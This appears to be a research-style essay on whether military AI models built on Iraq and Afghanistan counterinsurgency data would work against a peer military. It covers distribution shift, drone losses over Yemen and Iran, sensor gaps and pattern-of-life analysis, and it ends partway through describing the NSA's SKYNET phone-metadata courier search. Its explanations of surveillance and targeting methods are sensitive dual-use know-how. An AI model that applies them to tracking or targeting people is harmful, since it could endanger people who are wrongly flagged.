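# Counterinsurgency-Era Data and Military AI for War Between Peer Militaries

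## The argument and the data it concerns

Between 2001 and 2021 the United States and its allies did most of their fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, against armed groups that had no aircraft and few means of shooting one down. A drone crew could watch a single compound for weeks and note who came and went. A brigade at war with Russia or China would have to find missile launchers that fire and drive off within minutes, while enemy air defences shoot down its drones, jammers cut its radio links and artillery hits its headquarters. Armed forces now use machine-learning models to find targets and advise staffs, and much of the combat data behind the early models came from Iraq and Afghanistan. Whether models with that history would work against an enemy like Russia or China is disputed, and the disagreement is about what the data recorded and could not have recorded.

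### Counterinsurgency and high-intensity conflict

Counterinsurgency is war against irregular armed groups living among a population. High-intensity conflict, which the US Army calls large-scale combat operations, is sustained fighting between large regular forces. A peer military is a state force able to contest its opponent on land, at sea, in the air, in space and across the radio spectrum. Contested airspace is airspace where an enemy can shoot down aircraft or jam their sensors and data links. This alone accounts for a good part of the contrast between counterinsurgency and high-intensity conflict.

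Caroline Bechtel, an army intelligence officer, compared the two in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, soon after the Army published a new edition of its operations manual, FM 3-0, in October 2017. Her essay is about intelligence staffs, which produced much of the data and now use much of the software. The table is based on her comparison and the passages of the manual she used.

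| | Counterinsurgency | High-intensity conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Small irregular groups with limited ground weapons and little or nothing in other domains | Large regular forces able to compete on land, at sea and in the air |
| Airspace | Uncontested; drones watch without a break | Contested; the enemy may cut off all drone video from deep in its territory |
| Tempo | Scheduled deployments, repeated missions, fixed bases | Command posts that may move every 24 hours or less to survive; less time for each assessment |
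| Targets | Individuals and the networks around them | Assets that let the enemy fight, such as ammunition stores |
| Population | At the centre of the analysis: leaders, tribes, local politics | Behind terrain and enemy capabilities |
| Communications | Dependable; a battalion can draw on the products of national agencies | Open to hacking and disruption; staffs need analogue backups |
| Main intelligence sources | Informants, detainees, intercepted signals | Intercepted signals and imagery |

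The table simplifies a good deal. Iraqi insurgents did shoot down helicopters, and Bechtel considers counterinsurgency difficult because of its politics. She wrote that the targeting methods analysts had practised for a decade and a half have "limited application to large-scale combat operations", and that whole units were learning that kind of war for the first time. The argument about models extends her point about people to software.

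National strategy changed at about the same time as the manual. The National Defense Strategy of January 2018 put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism, and the 2022 strategy made China the "pacing challenge", the threat against which the Pentagon measured itself. The Army's 2022 edition of FM 3-0 kept large-scale combat at the centre. But the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), released on January 23, puts the homeland and the Western Hemisphere first and deterring China in the Indo-Pacific second. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, calls this a demotion. The think tank CSIS, in *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* (2026), pointed out that the document still emphasises deterring China. The demotion changes little for AI models, because a force that prepares to defend the First Island Chain,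 which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, is preparing to fight a peer. *Department of War Releases National Defense Strategy* (2026) lists defences along that chain among the strategy's aims.

### What the wars left on record

Drones recorded full-motion video, which is continuous aerial footage of a place or person. Long observation let analysts learn a pattern of life, meaning the regular movements and contacts of a person, group or place. Units filed incident reports with the time, place and type of each attack, and the kind of attack forecaster that *Raven Sentry* describes can be built from such reports. Intelligence agencies gathered phone metadata, which shows who called whom, when and from where. Raiding parties searched captured places for phones, laptops, papers and bomb parts, a practice called site exploitation. Maintenance crews logged failed parts, and medical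 staff logged wounds and treatments.

Breaking Defense's *AI In The Grey Zone* (2020) describes a cycle in which each capture brought in a new batch of phones, documents and interrogation transcripts, which analysts searched for the next target. Special Operations Command took up artificial intelligence because its analysts could no longer get through the volume. As a result of this cycle, the data is plentiful where drones flew and raiders landed and sparse elsewhere, so it is not an even sample of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, let alone of war in general.

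Two sorts of software matter here. A targeting model detects, identifies, tracks or ranks possible targets; Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for recognising objects in drone video, is the best-known source of them. A decision-support system is broader: it gathers data and offers staff assessments, forecasts, rankings or options, and leaves the decision to people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, define such a system by six functions:

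- ingest data of many kinds into one continuously updated knowledge base;
- generate insights suited to each user's role;
- enable users to build their own displays and reports;
- automate steps that carry out a decision, such as formatting and sending a fire order;
- share the knowledge base with other authorised users;
- interface directly with existing military systems, so that nobody retypes information.

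Most of the functions on this list do not depend on learning from past wars, which narrows the argument. Software that passes a target's coordinates to an artillery system does the same job in Helmand as in the Baltic, provided the network is working. Ranking threats does depend on such learning, as does alerting a commander to unusual enemy behaviour, one of the brief's examples under "generate". A system can identify behaviour as unusual only by comparing it with a record of usual behaviour. The argument therefore mainly concerns the generate function, along with any recognition model that sorts images before they enter the knowledge base.

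### Distribution shift

Write *x* for a model's input (an image, a call record, a month of incident reports) and *y* for the right answer (launcher, courier, attack tomorrow). A dataset is then a sample from a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*), which gives the frequency of every combination of the two. Developers choose a model *f* with a small average error on one part of the sample and test it on the rest. The test estimates

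R_old(*f*) = E_old[ loss(*f*(*x*), *y*) ],

the average error in the war that supplied the data. A commander in a new war needs R_new(*f*). Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it meets in use, in symbols P_old ≠ P_new. One formula connects the two errors:

R_new(*f*) = E_old[ w(*x*, *y*) · loss(*f*(*x*), *y*) ], with w(*x*, *y*) = P_new(*x*, *y*) / P_old(*x*, *y*).

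The formula weights each error on the old data by how common that kind of case is in the new war relative to the old data. If the weights *w* were known, the old tests would predict performance in the new war, but nobody knows them before a war. Where P_old is zero and P_new is not, the ratio is undefined, so no reweighting of the old tests can help.

Since P(*x*, *y*) equals both P(*x*)·P(*y* | *x*) and P(*y*)·P(*x* | *y*), a shift can come from changes in different factors, and the remedy depends on which factors changed.

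The distribution of a model's inputs, P(*x*), can change while the relationship between inputs and outputs, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. This happened with an experimental US Air Force targeting model that was thought to have a 90 percent success rate. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the true rate was closer to 25 percent. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* attributes the failure to training the model on sensor data from one vantage point and then using it on data from another. In a peer war, air defences would cause similar changes by forcing drones to fly higher or farther away.

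Class frequencies, P(*y*), can also change while each class looks the same as before. To take invented figures, suppose a blurred image is five times as likely to come from a military truck as from a civilian one, and that one truck in a hundred was military in the old data. Bayes's rule then gives a chance of 5/(5 + 99), about 5 percent, that the truck in the image is military. On a front line that civilians have fled, where half the trucks are military, the chance is 5/(5 + 1), about 83 percent. A model with the old frequencies built into its scores would miss a truck that it should flag. This shift is the easiest to correct, because anyone who knows the new frequencies can put them into the formula without retraining the model, though learning those frequencies in the middle of a war is harder.

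The problem is worse when the relation between input and label changes, so that P(*y* | *x*) itself shifts. Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute quoted by Breaking Defense, gives an example from the South China Sea, where ships of China's maritime militia can look like fishing boats. A model that had learned from other waters to label such a hull "fishing boat" would mislabel the militia ship even in a clear picture. Correcting the error would require new labels, not more pictures of fishing boats.

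A dataset can also lack support. Its support is the range of situations that occur in it, and a model trained on it has no evidence about situations outside that range. Twenty years of video over Afghanistan contain no Taliban battery of modern surface-to-air missiles, because the Taliban had none, and the report on the Air Force model notes how hard it is to get pictures of the Chinese and Russian types. What a model does with such an input is a separate problem. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a simple classifier that sorts enemy behaviour into four groups. The classifier assigns each new observation to the nearest group, such as "probable attack", and can attach a likelihood to the answer. It has no way to answer "unlike anything seen before". Developers can add that answer, but somebody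 then has to test it on strange inputs, which the dataset lacks.

Statistical tests can detect some of this. In a RAND volume on cybersecurity data, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) recommend the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples of a measured quantity could have come from the same distribution. They also recommend testing segments of a dataset to estimate how soon a model will need complete retraining. These tests deserve wider use, but they need data from the new war, and a test run on inputs alone will miss a change in what those inputs indicate. For example, if militia crews took over half a fishing fleet, the pictures would look the same as before.

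### The argument, weak and strong

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Most of the combat data that the United States and its allies gathered between 2001 and 2021 comes from counterinsurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan.
2. War against a peer military would produce data with a different P(*x*, *y*), including situations that never arose in those two countries.
3. A test shows how a model performs on the distribution that supplied the test, and on another distribution only so far as someone can show that the relevant parts are alike.
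4. Therefore good results on the old data give no assurance that a model will work against a peer.

This weak version of the argument claims that peer war lies outside the operating envelope of any model tested only on counterinsurgency data. Engineers define a system's operating envelope as the set of stated conditions under which someone has shown it to work. The first premise is narrower than it may look, since a developer can add commercial imagery, exercises, simulations or, more recently, data from Ukraine and Iran. The premise has to be checked for each model, and outsiders seldom can do this because armed forces rarely publish what data they used.

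The strong version of the argument is that the models will fail. This requires a further premise that the shift affects the features a model relies on, and is large enough to make its output useless or harmful. That premise does not follow from the first three, because a shift may be large and still harmless. For example, if the new war differs mainly in weather, language and local politics, a model that recognises a tank by its outline may perform almost as well as before.

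The two versions therefore need different evidence. Establishing the weak version requires showing only that the distributions differ in a relevant way and that no test spans the difference. A good test under peer-war conditions would rebut it, and so would a sound reason to think the relation between input and label is stable, such as the physics behind a radar return. Establishing the strong version requires measuring a drop in a model's performance on data from a peer war or a convincing stand-in, and repeating this for each type of model. It also requires a definition of failure, because a forecast that loses a third of its accuracy may still be better than the officer's guess or the old spreadsheet it replaced.

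Most of the published writing supports the weak version, or something near it. Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, found that machine learning could improve forecasts of which aircraft parts will fail. But they warned that it "cannot alleviate the scarcity of wartime data", and that spares packages based on peacetime records may or may not be adequate in war. They thought regular retraining could keep such models adaptable once fighting starts. Gavin Pearson of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and two co-authors had earlier made the more general point that armed forces often operate in new settings with very little training data. Their paper, *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* (Pearson, Jolley and Evans, 2018), listed coping with that as an open research question.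 It also asked whether a military tool should serve most of the spectrum of conflict or only one type of operation and adversary. Buyers of these systems ought to settle that question before they sign a contract.

Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, explains why the weak version matters more for some outputs than for others. If a classifier reports a tank, an operator can check the image, so errors come to light and trust can rest on a track record. If a system predicts what the enemy intends or drafts a plan, nobody can check the answer in advance, and a good plan may fail or a bad one succeed. Past performance is then a poor basis for trust, and Pfaff would judge the whole arrangement of people, tools and data by how well it fits its operating environment. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, also want tests of the whole arrangement.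 They argue that a model with acceptable results on a fixed benchmark may behave very differently in a targeting workflow that gives people seconds to judge each of thousands of outputs. Neither work is specifically about counterinsurgency data, but both add a factor missing from the formula for R_new, since the people who catch a model's errors also work under new conditions.

Simpson and colleagues come closest to the strong version. "No data exists for the wars of the future", they write, and they find it arguable whether data from past wars would be useful. They expect that automated command systems could become very good at handling the events in their training data but brittle towards everything else, with possibly catastrophic results. They support this with theory and analogies, such as stock-market flash crashes, but no measurements of a fielded model, and they would still automate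 functions that are complicated but well bounded. Ruzic reaches a similar conclusion by looking at procurement. He argues that laboratory measures correlate poorly with combat results once an enemy deploys countermeasures that no test range can reproduce. His evidence is about how quickly armies adapt their weapons, so it bears on models only indirectly. But his point about countermeasures is serious, because a peer enemy would keep changing P_new on purpose and might change it faster than anyone could retrain a model.

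People with long experience of these tools have also made the opposing case. General Richard Clarke, then head of Special Operations Command, told a Hudson Institute audience in 2020 that the whole military could use the targeting approach his command had developed against terrorists. Richard Shultz, a Tufts University professor who had written on AI with Clarke, said that the team behind Project Maven was already applying its technology to great-power conflict, Breaking Defense reported. According to the article, Russia and China prefer to act through proxies and propaganda below the threshold of open war, where the work resembles tracking a terrorist network, and even a full-scale war would be fought in cities full of civilians, phones and cheap drones.

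One can accept much of this and still hold the weak version of the argument, because Clarke's claim is mainly about a method: combining sources, shortening the cycle from detection to decision and sparing hundreds of analysts. A staff can use the same method in the next war. But the method's success is not evidence that what a model learned from a particular set of images or call records will also apply there.

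### If the next war is irregular again

A different objection is that the reasoning, even if sound, may not be relevant because the peer war may not come. Christian Tripodi and Matthew Wiger, in a later essay for the Modern War Institute, count 127 civil wars among the 152 conflicts between 1945 and 1999 that killed more than a thousand people. They think Western soldiers remain far likelier to fight in a civil war, or support a side in one, than to fight another great power. They recall that the US Army purged its counterinsurgency expertise after Vietnam and suffered for it in conflicts from El Salvador to Iraq. A speaker in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Are Some Militaries Better at Counterinsurgency than Others* (2024) expects the same to happen again, because the Pentagon would like to be rid of small wars but will not have the choice.

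The base rate is a good reason to keep the old data and the people who understand it. It is weaker as a forecast of the next war, and confident forecasts of that kind have a poor record. According to an article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, advocates of counterinsurgency claimed in the mid-2000s that all future wars would be fought among the people, over hearts and minds, and would look nothing like the large-scale combat of the past. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 proved that claim wrong. Official intentions are no better at predicting the next war. Medill on the Hill's *New defense strategy prioritizes China as lawmakers question Middle East operations* (2026) describes an exchange in which Senator Tim Kaine quoted the new strategy's promise of no more "endless wars, regime change and nation building" to a Pentagon official, and asked whether the country had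 learned nothing from 25 years of war in the Middle East.

The argument about data does not depend on how likely a war against a peer is, however. It is only that results from Iraq and Afghanistan give no assurance about how the models would perform in one. Someone who puts the chance of such a war at one in twenty can accept every step, and may still want the models tested for it because of the consequences of losing. An army that rebuilt its models on data from tank battles and missile duels would have the same problem if it then had to police a city.

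Tripodi and Wiger make a stronger point when they argue that a war between great powers would itself include irregular fighting by proxies, partisans and occupied populations. Bechtel likewise expected stability operations and counterinsurgency to follow large-scale combat. Planners have sometimes left this out. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Multi-Dimensional Modeling for Irregular Warfare* describes a wargame of an Indo-Pacific invasion in which the organisers removed the civilian population so that American and Chinese tanks could fight without distraction. The simulated war soon became more complicated than the design allowed. P_new would therefore probably be a mixture, with some stretches behind the front much like Iraq in 2006 and others unlike anything in the existing data. A model might do well in the first and badly in the second on the same day, and a commander could learn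 very little about either from an average score over both.

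## Surveillance when the airspace is contested

American drones could film Iraq and Afghanistan for two decades because people on the ground had almost no weapons that could reach them. The MQ-9 Reaper, one of the main aircraft of those wars, can stay up for 24 hours and climb to 50,000 feet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Houthis Shoot Down Third MQ-9; Five Now Lost to Hostile Fire*. But it is slow, with a top speed of around 480 kilometres an hour, according to TRT World's *US loses 11 MQ-9 Reaper drones worth over $330M*. Its designers assumed that the United States would already control the air.

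A Reaper would circle over one road or compound with its camera on the same spot, sending video by satellite to pilots and analysts who were often on another continent. When its fuel ran low, a second aircraft took over. General Stanley McChrystal, quoted in Bechtel's Modern War Institute essay, called the result the "unblinking eye". Video of this kind is easy for software to analyse. At 30 frames a second, a truck doing 40 kilometres an hour moves less than 40 centimetres between frames, so it is easy to match from one frame to the next. The footage covers the same street day after day, so one day can be compared with another. Gaps are usually due to weather, maintenance or a more urgent job elsewhere, which have little to do with enemy defences on that street.

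CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that cameras consistently outnumbered trained analysts in both wars, and that some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. There are no precise public figures for how much video the drones collected before Project Maven or how much of it went unwatched. To give a sense of scale, CSIS cites Maxar, a commercial satellite company, whose chief technology officer said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, estimated that analysts spent 97 percent of their working hours gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it, though this does not show what share of the video they watched.

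The backlog matters for training because video that nobody watched has no labels. Labeling it now would mostly add detail about the same streets.

### Losses over Yemen, the Black Sea and Iran

The Houthis, an armed movement that holds the north of Yemen, have repeatedly shot down Reaper drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted five U.S. Reapers lost to hostile action in just over a year by April 2024, most of them to the Houthis. In September 2024 the Pentagon acknowledged two more. It called the Houthis' claim to have shot down ten since the previous November "not accurate" but would not give its own number, according to ABC News' *US military acknowledges Yemen's Houthi rebels shot down 2 MQ-9 Reaper drones*.

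The United States then lost Reapers faster, including seven between March 31 and April 22 (Fortune, 2025). A defence official quoted in OPB's *Houthi rebels have shot down 7 US Reaper drones worth $200 million* (2025) said hostile fire was the likely cause, though investigations were still open and heavier American bombing had exposed the drones to more risk. Reapers generally fly above 40,000 feet, so height does not seem to have protected them much. Iran supplied at least some of the Houthis' weapons, but the Houthis are not a peer military, so their results are best read as a minimum for what Russia or China could do.

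The war in Ukraine adds one American loss, a Reaper that crashed in March 2023 after a Russian fighter collided with it while intercepting it over the Black Sea. That July, Russian fighters over Syria dropped flares in the path of two other Reapers and damaged them. A state with an air force can evidently stop a drone without firing a missile or being at war with its owner. But the collision over the Black Sea provides little evidence about the air defences over Ukraine itself.

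Iran has destroyed far more Reapers since the war began on February 28, 2026. TRT World reported 11 lost by March 10, and Stars and Stripes (2026) reported 24 in May. By August 13 at least 45 had been lost, about a quarter of the 185 that the Air Force and Marine Corps owned before the war, according to officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). In early December the total was 51, plus 18 Gray Eagles, a related but smaller drone, according to *Iran war costs US 69 military drones since February, NYT reports* (2026). Public lists lag behind these counts. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, includes only three drones of the Gray Eagle's family, and the eight drones of all types lost in November explain only part of the difference.

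None of these counts includes flying hours, so outsiders cannot work out a loss rate per sortie. The United States lost eleven Reapers in the first eleven days and about six between mid-August and early December. The slower losses could mean that Iranian defences had weakened or that crews kept farther away from them. The Reaper remained useful throughout. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's top officer, told lawmakers in May that it was a "most valuable player" in the war and that no other aircraft came close to its number of strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). Iran's defences therefore did not end drone surveillance, but they destroyed aircraft that the United States cannot easily replace, since the manufacturer closed the production line in 2025.

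The Pentagon covered part of the shortfall by moving drones from the commands responsible for Europe, Asia, Africa and the Western Hemisphere, according to Report.az's *NYT* (2026). A war in the Gulf will therefore have reduced the surveillance record of places where nobody was shooting at drones. A war with China would presumably make this worse. In late November American aircraft were bombing air defences and missile sites around the Strait of Hormuz almost every other day, and they could not count on doing the same along the Chinese coast.

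### Links, ground stations and the exercise of October 2020

An enemy can also attack a drone's connections instead of the drone itself. A jammer that transmits enough noise on a satellite link's frequency can block the signal, which stops the video and may cause the crew to lose the aircraft. An official said in the story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that some of the Reapers lost in the Iran war crashed after their links failed. The official gave neither a number nor a cause, so the crashes do not prove that Iran jammed them. Jamming satellite navigation may leave the camera recording a clear picture while the system attaches the wrong coordinates to it. A model that files sightings by location would then take in these errors, which are harder to notice than gaps in the footage.

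The ground stations that receive the data are at known locations. When Iran attacked Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar on June 23, 2025, it probably destroyed a dome that housed a $15 million terminal for secure satellite communications, according to The Independent's *Satellite photos suggest Iran attack on Qatar air base hit geodesic dome*. Iran's attacks were more systematic in 2026. An Associated Press analysis, in The Times of Israel's *Iran strikes on US Mideast bases first took out early-warning systems*, counted more than 115 damaging strikes on 26 sites through August, with radars among the first targets. A satellite photograph in ABC News' *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026) shows extensive damage to the satellite communications system at the US naval base in Bahrain. The Fifth Fleet moved its headquarters from there to Florida, according to *Iranian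 strikes damaged 228 US military sites in Middle East* (Gungor, 2026). None of these reports states how much drone video the strikes interrupted. Losing a dish does not necessarily stop the video, because the Reapers kept flying and data can take other routes.

In a US joint exercise in October 2020, the American team lost access to its networks almost immediately. The exercise tested a new concept for how the services would fight together. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in a speech the following July that the team playing the enemy "ran rings around" the American side. The Pentagon would not name the exercise, which was classified, but an official told Defense One (2021) that one scenario concerned a battle for Taiwan. The American team had tried to establish information dominance "just like it has been for the last 20 years", Hyten said in remarks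 quoted by The Independent, and the training data comes from that same period.

A wargame's result depends on what its organisers allow the enemy team to do, so it is not a measurement like a count of wrecked drones. Outsiders cannot check whether the organisers were too generous in this case. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, conceded in a commentary that American teams lose wargames all the time, but it considered this defeat serious because the failed concept was meant to align the planning of all the services and had assumed a command of information like that of the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon evidently took the defeat seriously as well, and it developed a replacement called "expanded maneuver". Hyten presented the replacement in the same speech, as Vergun (2021) reported in *DOD Focuses on Aspirational Challenges in Future Warfighting*. According to Breaking Defense, the main change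 was recognising that the data needed to win would be unobtainable unless space and cyberspace were protected.

### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

Fewer drones and broken links mean longer intervals between looks at the same place. Whether this matters depends on how long a target stays put. Suppose the length of its stay is random and follows an exponential distribution with mean *T*. The chance that it is still there at a time *t* after the sighting is then

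P(still there) = exp(−*t*/*T*).

The table applies this to three invented targets. The command post's mean stay is based on Bechtel's warning that such posts may have to move every 24 hours.

| Time since the sighting | Bomb workshop, *T* = 30 days | Command post, *T* = 24 hours | Mobile launcher, *T* = 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | over 99.9% | 99% | 72% |
| 1 hour | 99.9% | 96% | 14% |
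| 6 hours | 99% | 78% | under 0.001% |
| 24 hours | 97% | 37% | practically nil |

A staff that wants to be 90 percent sure that the target has not moved can accept a delay of at most *T* · ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 *T*. This is a little over three days for the workshop and a little over three minutes for the launcher. A system that takes an hour to pass a sighting from the camera to the person who decides would have worked well against the workshop, so nobody would have had reason to record the delay as a fault.

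The exponential distribution assumes that a launcher that has already stood in a field for 25 minutes is as likely to remain for another ten as one that has just arrived. Real crews don't behave this way, because they follow a drill when they fire and drive off. If every crew left exactly 30 minutes after arriving, and a drone spotted a launcher at a random moment of its stay, the chance of finding it there ten minutes later would be 67 percent, close to the 72 in the table. After 30 minutes the chance would be zero, but the exponential formula still gives 37 percent. A model with the wrong distribution could therefore seem accurate for short delays but lead forces to fire missiles at empty fields after longer ones.

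Long intervals between looks also cause a sensor to miss many stops entirely. If it looks at a place once every *D* hours, the chance that a stop coincides with at least one look is (*T*/*D*)(1 − exp(−*D*/*T*)). With a look every six hours, the sensor catches more than 99 percent of the workshop's stays but only about one launcher stop in twelve. The launcher stops it catches last about an hour on average, instead of 30 minutes, because a longer stop is more likely to coincide with a look. The record would therefore contain too many slow crews, and a model trained on it would overestimate how long launchers stay in one place.

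### Gaps that follow the defences

That bias arises even when the sensor covers every place equally often. In a peer war, coverage would be uneven, because commanders keep drones away from missile batteries, and an enemy puts its batteries around whatever it most wants to protect. Drones would therefore observe the best-defended targets least often. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", meaning that the chance an observation is missing depends on what it would have shown.

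An enemy might have 100 launchers, with a missile battery protecting half of them. If drones see 60 percent of the unprotected launchers and 10 percent of the protected ones on a given day, the record will contain 30 unprotected launchers and 5 protected ones. A model trained on that record would estimate that the enemy protects one launcher in seven, when it actually protects one in two. If software also uses past sightings to choose where drones look next, it will send them more often to unprotected areas, because they have found more launchers there, and the imbalance in the record will grow.

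The standard correction is to divide the number of sightings in each group by the group's chance of being seen. Here 30/0.6 and 5/0.1 both give 50, the right answer. But in a war nobody knows those chances. If an analyst guessed 20 percent for the protected launchers, the estimate would drop to 25. If drones cannot get near the battery at all, there are no sightings to divide, and the problem becomes the lack of support described earlier.

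A gap in coverage can itself be informative, though. When drones keep disappearing over one valley, the valley probably contains something that shoots them down. Developers can use this by giving a model separate codes for "looked and found nothing" and "could not look", which a careless design would record as the same zero. But a model can learn little about the second code from the Iraq and Afghanistan archive, because missiles seldom caused the gaps there. A failed data link would also leave the same gap as a missile, and an enemy who knew how the software worked could put a dummy battery in an empty valley to draw attention to it. Gaps are most damaging to pattern-of-life models, which depend on long, unbroken observation.

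### Satellites, small drones and stand-off radar

One reply to all of this is that the Reaper was only ever one source of pictures, and that armed forces now have others.

Satellites can pass over any country above the reach of ordinary air defences, so they restore wide coverage of places that no drone can approach. For anything that stays put, they come close to fully replacing drones. After the attack on Al Udeid, Planet Labs satellites showed the damaged site every day from June 25. Daily images are enough to reveal a missing dome, but by the formula above they would catch only about one in 48 of the launcher's half-hour stops. Military satellites may return more often, and a large enough constellation would narrow the gap, but a series of stills does not show where a vehicle went in between. Ten minutes after an image is taken, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere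 within 6.7 kilometres, an area of 140 square kilometres that may hold many similar trucks.

Access to commercial images can also end when a war starts. During the war with Iran, major providers with American contracts delayed or blocked the public release of images at the request of US officials. According to The Times of Israel, the Associated Press could get no high-quality images of Camp Buehring, a battered US base in Kuwait, from reliable providers between early March and late August. This did not hinder the Pentagon, but a university laboratory or small ally that relied on such images to retrain its models would have lacked them for most of the war.

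Small drones bring back real video and are cheap enough to lose in large numbers. For the same reasons, the Pentagon wants to replace the Reaper with cheaper armed surveillance drones that can swarm their targets. But the smallest types often have less than an hour of battery life, so they watch only the front line and a strip behind it. They don't reach rear depots, reserves and long-range launchers, which leaves the footage very dense near the front and thin beyond it. Small drones also film from lower altitudes and different angles than a Reaper, and recognition models may or may not work on such footage. They too depend on radio links unless they can navigate and store images on their own, in which case the images arrive late or not at all.

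Radar aircraft can stay beyond the range of many missiles while following vehicles over a wide area, at night and through cloud. Of the substitutes, they come closest to restoring continuous coverage, but they provide less detail. The radar shows a vehicle's speed and direction, but often not its type, and it cannot show faces. Hills block the beam, and a radar set to detect movement loses a launcher when it stops to fire. The aircraft are also few, and they are vulnerable at their bases. In March 2026 an Iranian attack damaged an E-3 Sentry, a large American radar plane, at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Gungor, citing a Washington Post analysis, describes it as destroyed after the Air Force had repeatedly parked it on an unprotected taxiway. The E-3 mainly watches for other aircraft, but planes that watch the ground need the same runways and tankers, and Iran also damaged five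 tankers at that base. The Congressional Research Service counts the E-3 among aircraft that are "aging and limited in number".

Armed forces would use these sources together, sending a small drone to check what a radar or satellite had detected. This could restore much of what the Reaper used to provide. To be useful against a launcher, the process has to take only minutes, which requires a working network, and the American side in the October 2020 exercise lost its network almost immediately.

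## Learning the pattern of life

Even unbroken video does not show an analyst which of a thousand cars to follow. An insurgent in Iraq wore no uniform and drove the same kind of car as his neighbours, so analysts usually identified him by where he went, whom he met and how he used his phone. American intelligence agencies developed a method for finding such enemies, called activity-based intelligence.

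Cold War analysts mostly started from a known object, such as a bomber or a missile site, and watched it. In activity-based intelligence, analysts start from events. Every record, whether a drone sighting, a phone call or an informant's tip, gets a place and a time as soon as it comes in. Analysts pool the records before anyone studies them closely, and they keep old ones because a car outside a house in March may become interesting only in June, when a prisoner mentions the house. In *Targeting the Islamic State*, Kreuzer and Dallaire (2017) wanted modern air campaigns to adopt this approach, but thought it would require a major overhaul of how the Air Force organises, trains and equips its intelligence forces.

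### How one raid supplied the next

Special operations forces combined this kind of analysis with raids in a cycle called find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse, disseminate, or F3EAD, pronounced "feed" according to Small Wars Journal's *F3EAD* (2012). Finding means getting a starting point, usually a name or a phone number. Fixing means working out where that person will be. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) enhanced systems to augment High-Value Target (HVT) location* (Al Nahyan, 2019), a student paper from the Marine Corps University, places the pattern of life in this step. Finishing means capturing or killing the target. The force then exploits and analyses whatever it brought back, including phones, papers and any prisoner's account, and passes the results to anyone who can use them, possibly to prepare the next raid.

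Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell (2008), in *Employing ISR*, had already stressed the value of the exploitation step, which drew leads for each raid from the one before. The loop was good for dismantling a network, but it produced a lopsided dataset. Suppose a network has 100 members, of whom ninety have two contacts each and ten have twenty. Their phones hold 90 × 2 + 10 × 20 = 380 entries, of which 200 point to the ten well-connected members. A team that picks its next target at random from those entries will choose one of the ten 53 percent of the time, although they make up a tenth of the network. After a few months the files will describe busy organisers in detail but contain little about members who avoided phones or about cells that had no contact with anyone already caught.

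The records also contain few people who were investigated and cleared, because forces seldom raid a house without some suspicion. A model needs examples of such people to learn what harmless behaviour looks like. Developers can fill the gap with random members of the public and assume that they are innocent. That assumption is nearly always right, but a random sample includes very few people who look like insurgents but are not, such as smugglers, journalists and travelling salesmen. In the notation used earlier, P_old therefore describes people who already had a file and members of the public whom nobody had checked.

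Against a regular army, the cycle would run short of material at the exploit step. Raiding parties can seldom reach a headquarters far behind the front and seize its laptops, and Bechtel, in a Modern War Institute essay, expects intelligence from detainees to be harder to use. Small Wars Journal's *F3EAD* (2025), a summary of an article by the firm Grey Dynamics, rejects the idea that the cycle is a relic of the wars after 2001. It argues that the cycle's real value lies in linking intelligence and operations closely enough to keep up a fast tempo. Like General Clarke's claim, this argument is about the method, not the data gathered with it.

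### Inside a pattern-of-life model

A pattern-of-life model starts with a baseline, which is an estimate of normal activity for a place or person at a given time, such as four vehicles a day at a certain compound. It then scores each new observation by how surprising it is. If *X* is the number of vehicles in a day, *x* the number actually seen and λ the normal mean, a common score is

score = −log P(*X* ≥ *x* | λ),

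which rises as the observed number becomes less likely on a normal day. The software raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Links between people and places add information that no single count contains. Two phones may call each other or keep appearing at the same phone mast, and a van may stop at two houses on opposite sides of a city. A slightly odd journey can deserve attention because the traveller has met a known bomb-maker. An analyst reviews the alarms and discards those caused by ordinary events such as weddings and funerals.

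The baseline and the score measure how unusual something is, not whether it is hostile. Judging whether something unusual is dangerous depends on past cases or on the analyst's experience. In the American archive, both came largely from counterinsurgency.

### The SKYNET documents

The most detailed public example is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that looked for couriers carrying messages for al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan. It became public in May 2015 through two sets of leaked slides.

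One set, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describes the analysts' everyday tools, which used call records from major Pakistani phone companies. An analyst could search for people who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore or Faisalabad and back in the past month, and for whom they called on arrival. Other rules picked out phones that only received calls, changed SIM cards often or were repeatedly switched off. The software also looked for "sidekicks" who made the same journey and for phones at the same mast when the traveller arrived. A person then reviewed the travel reports and set priorities.

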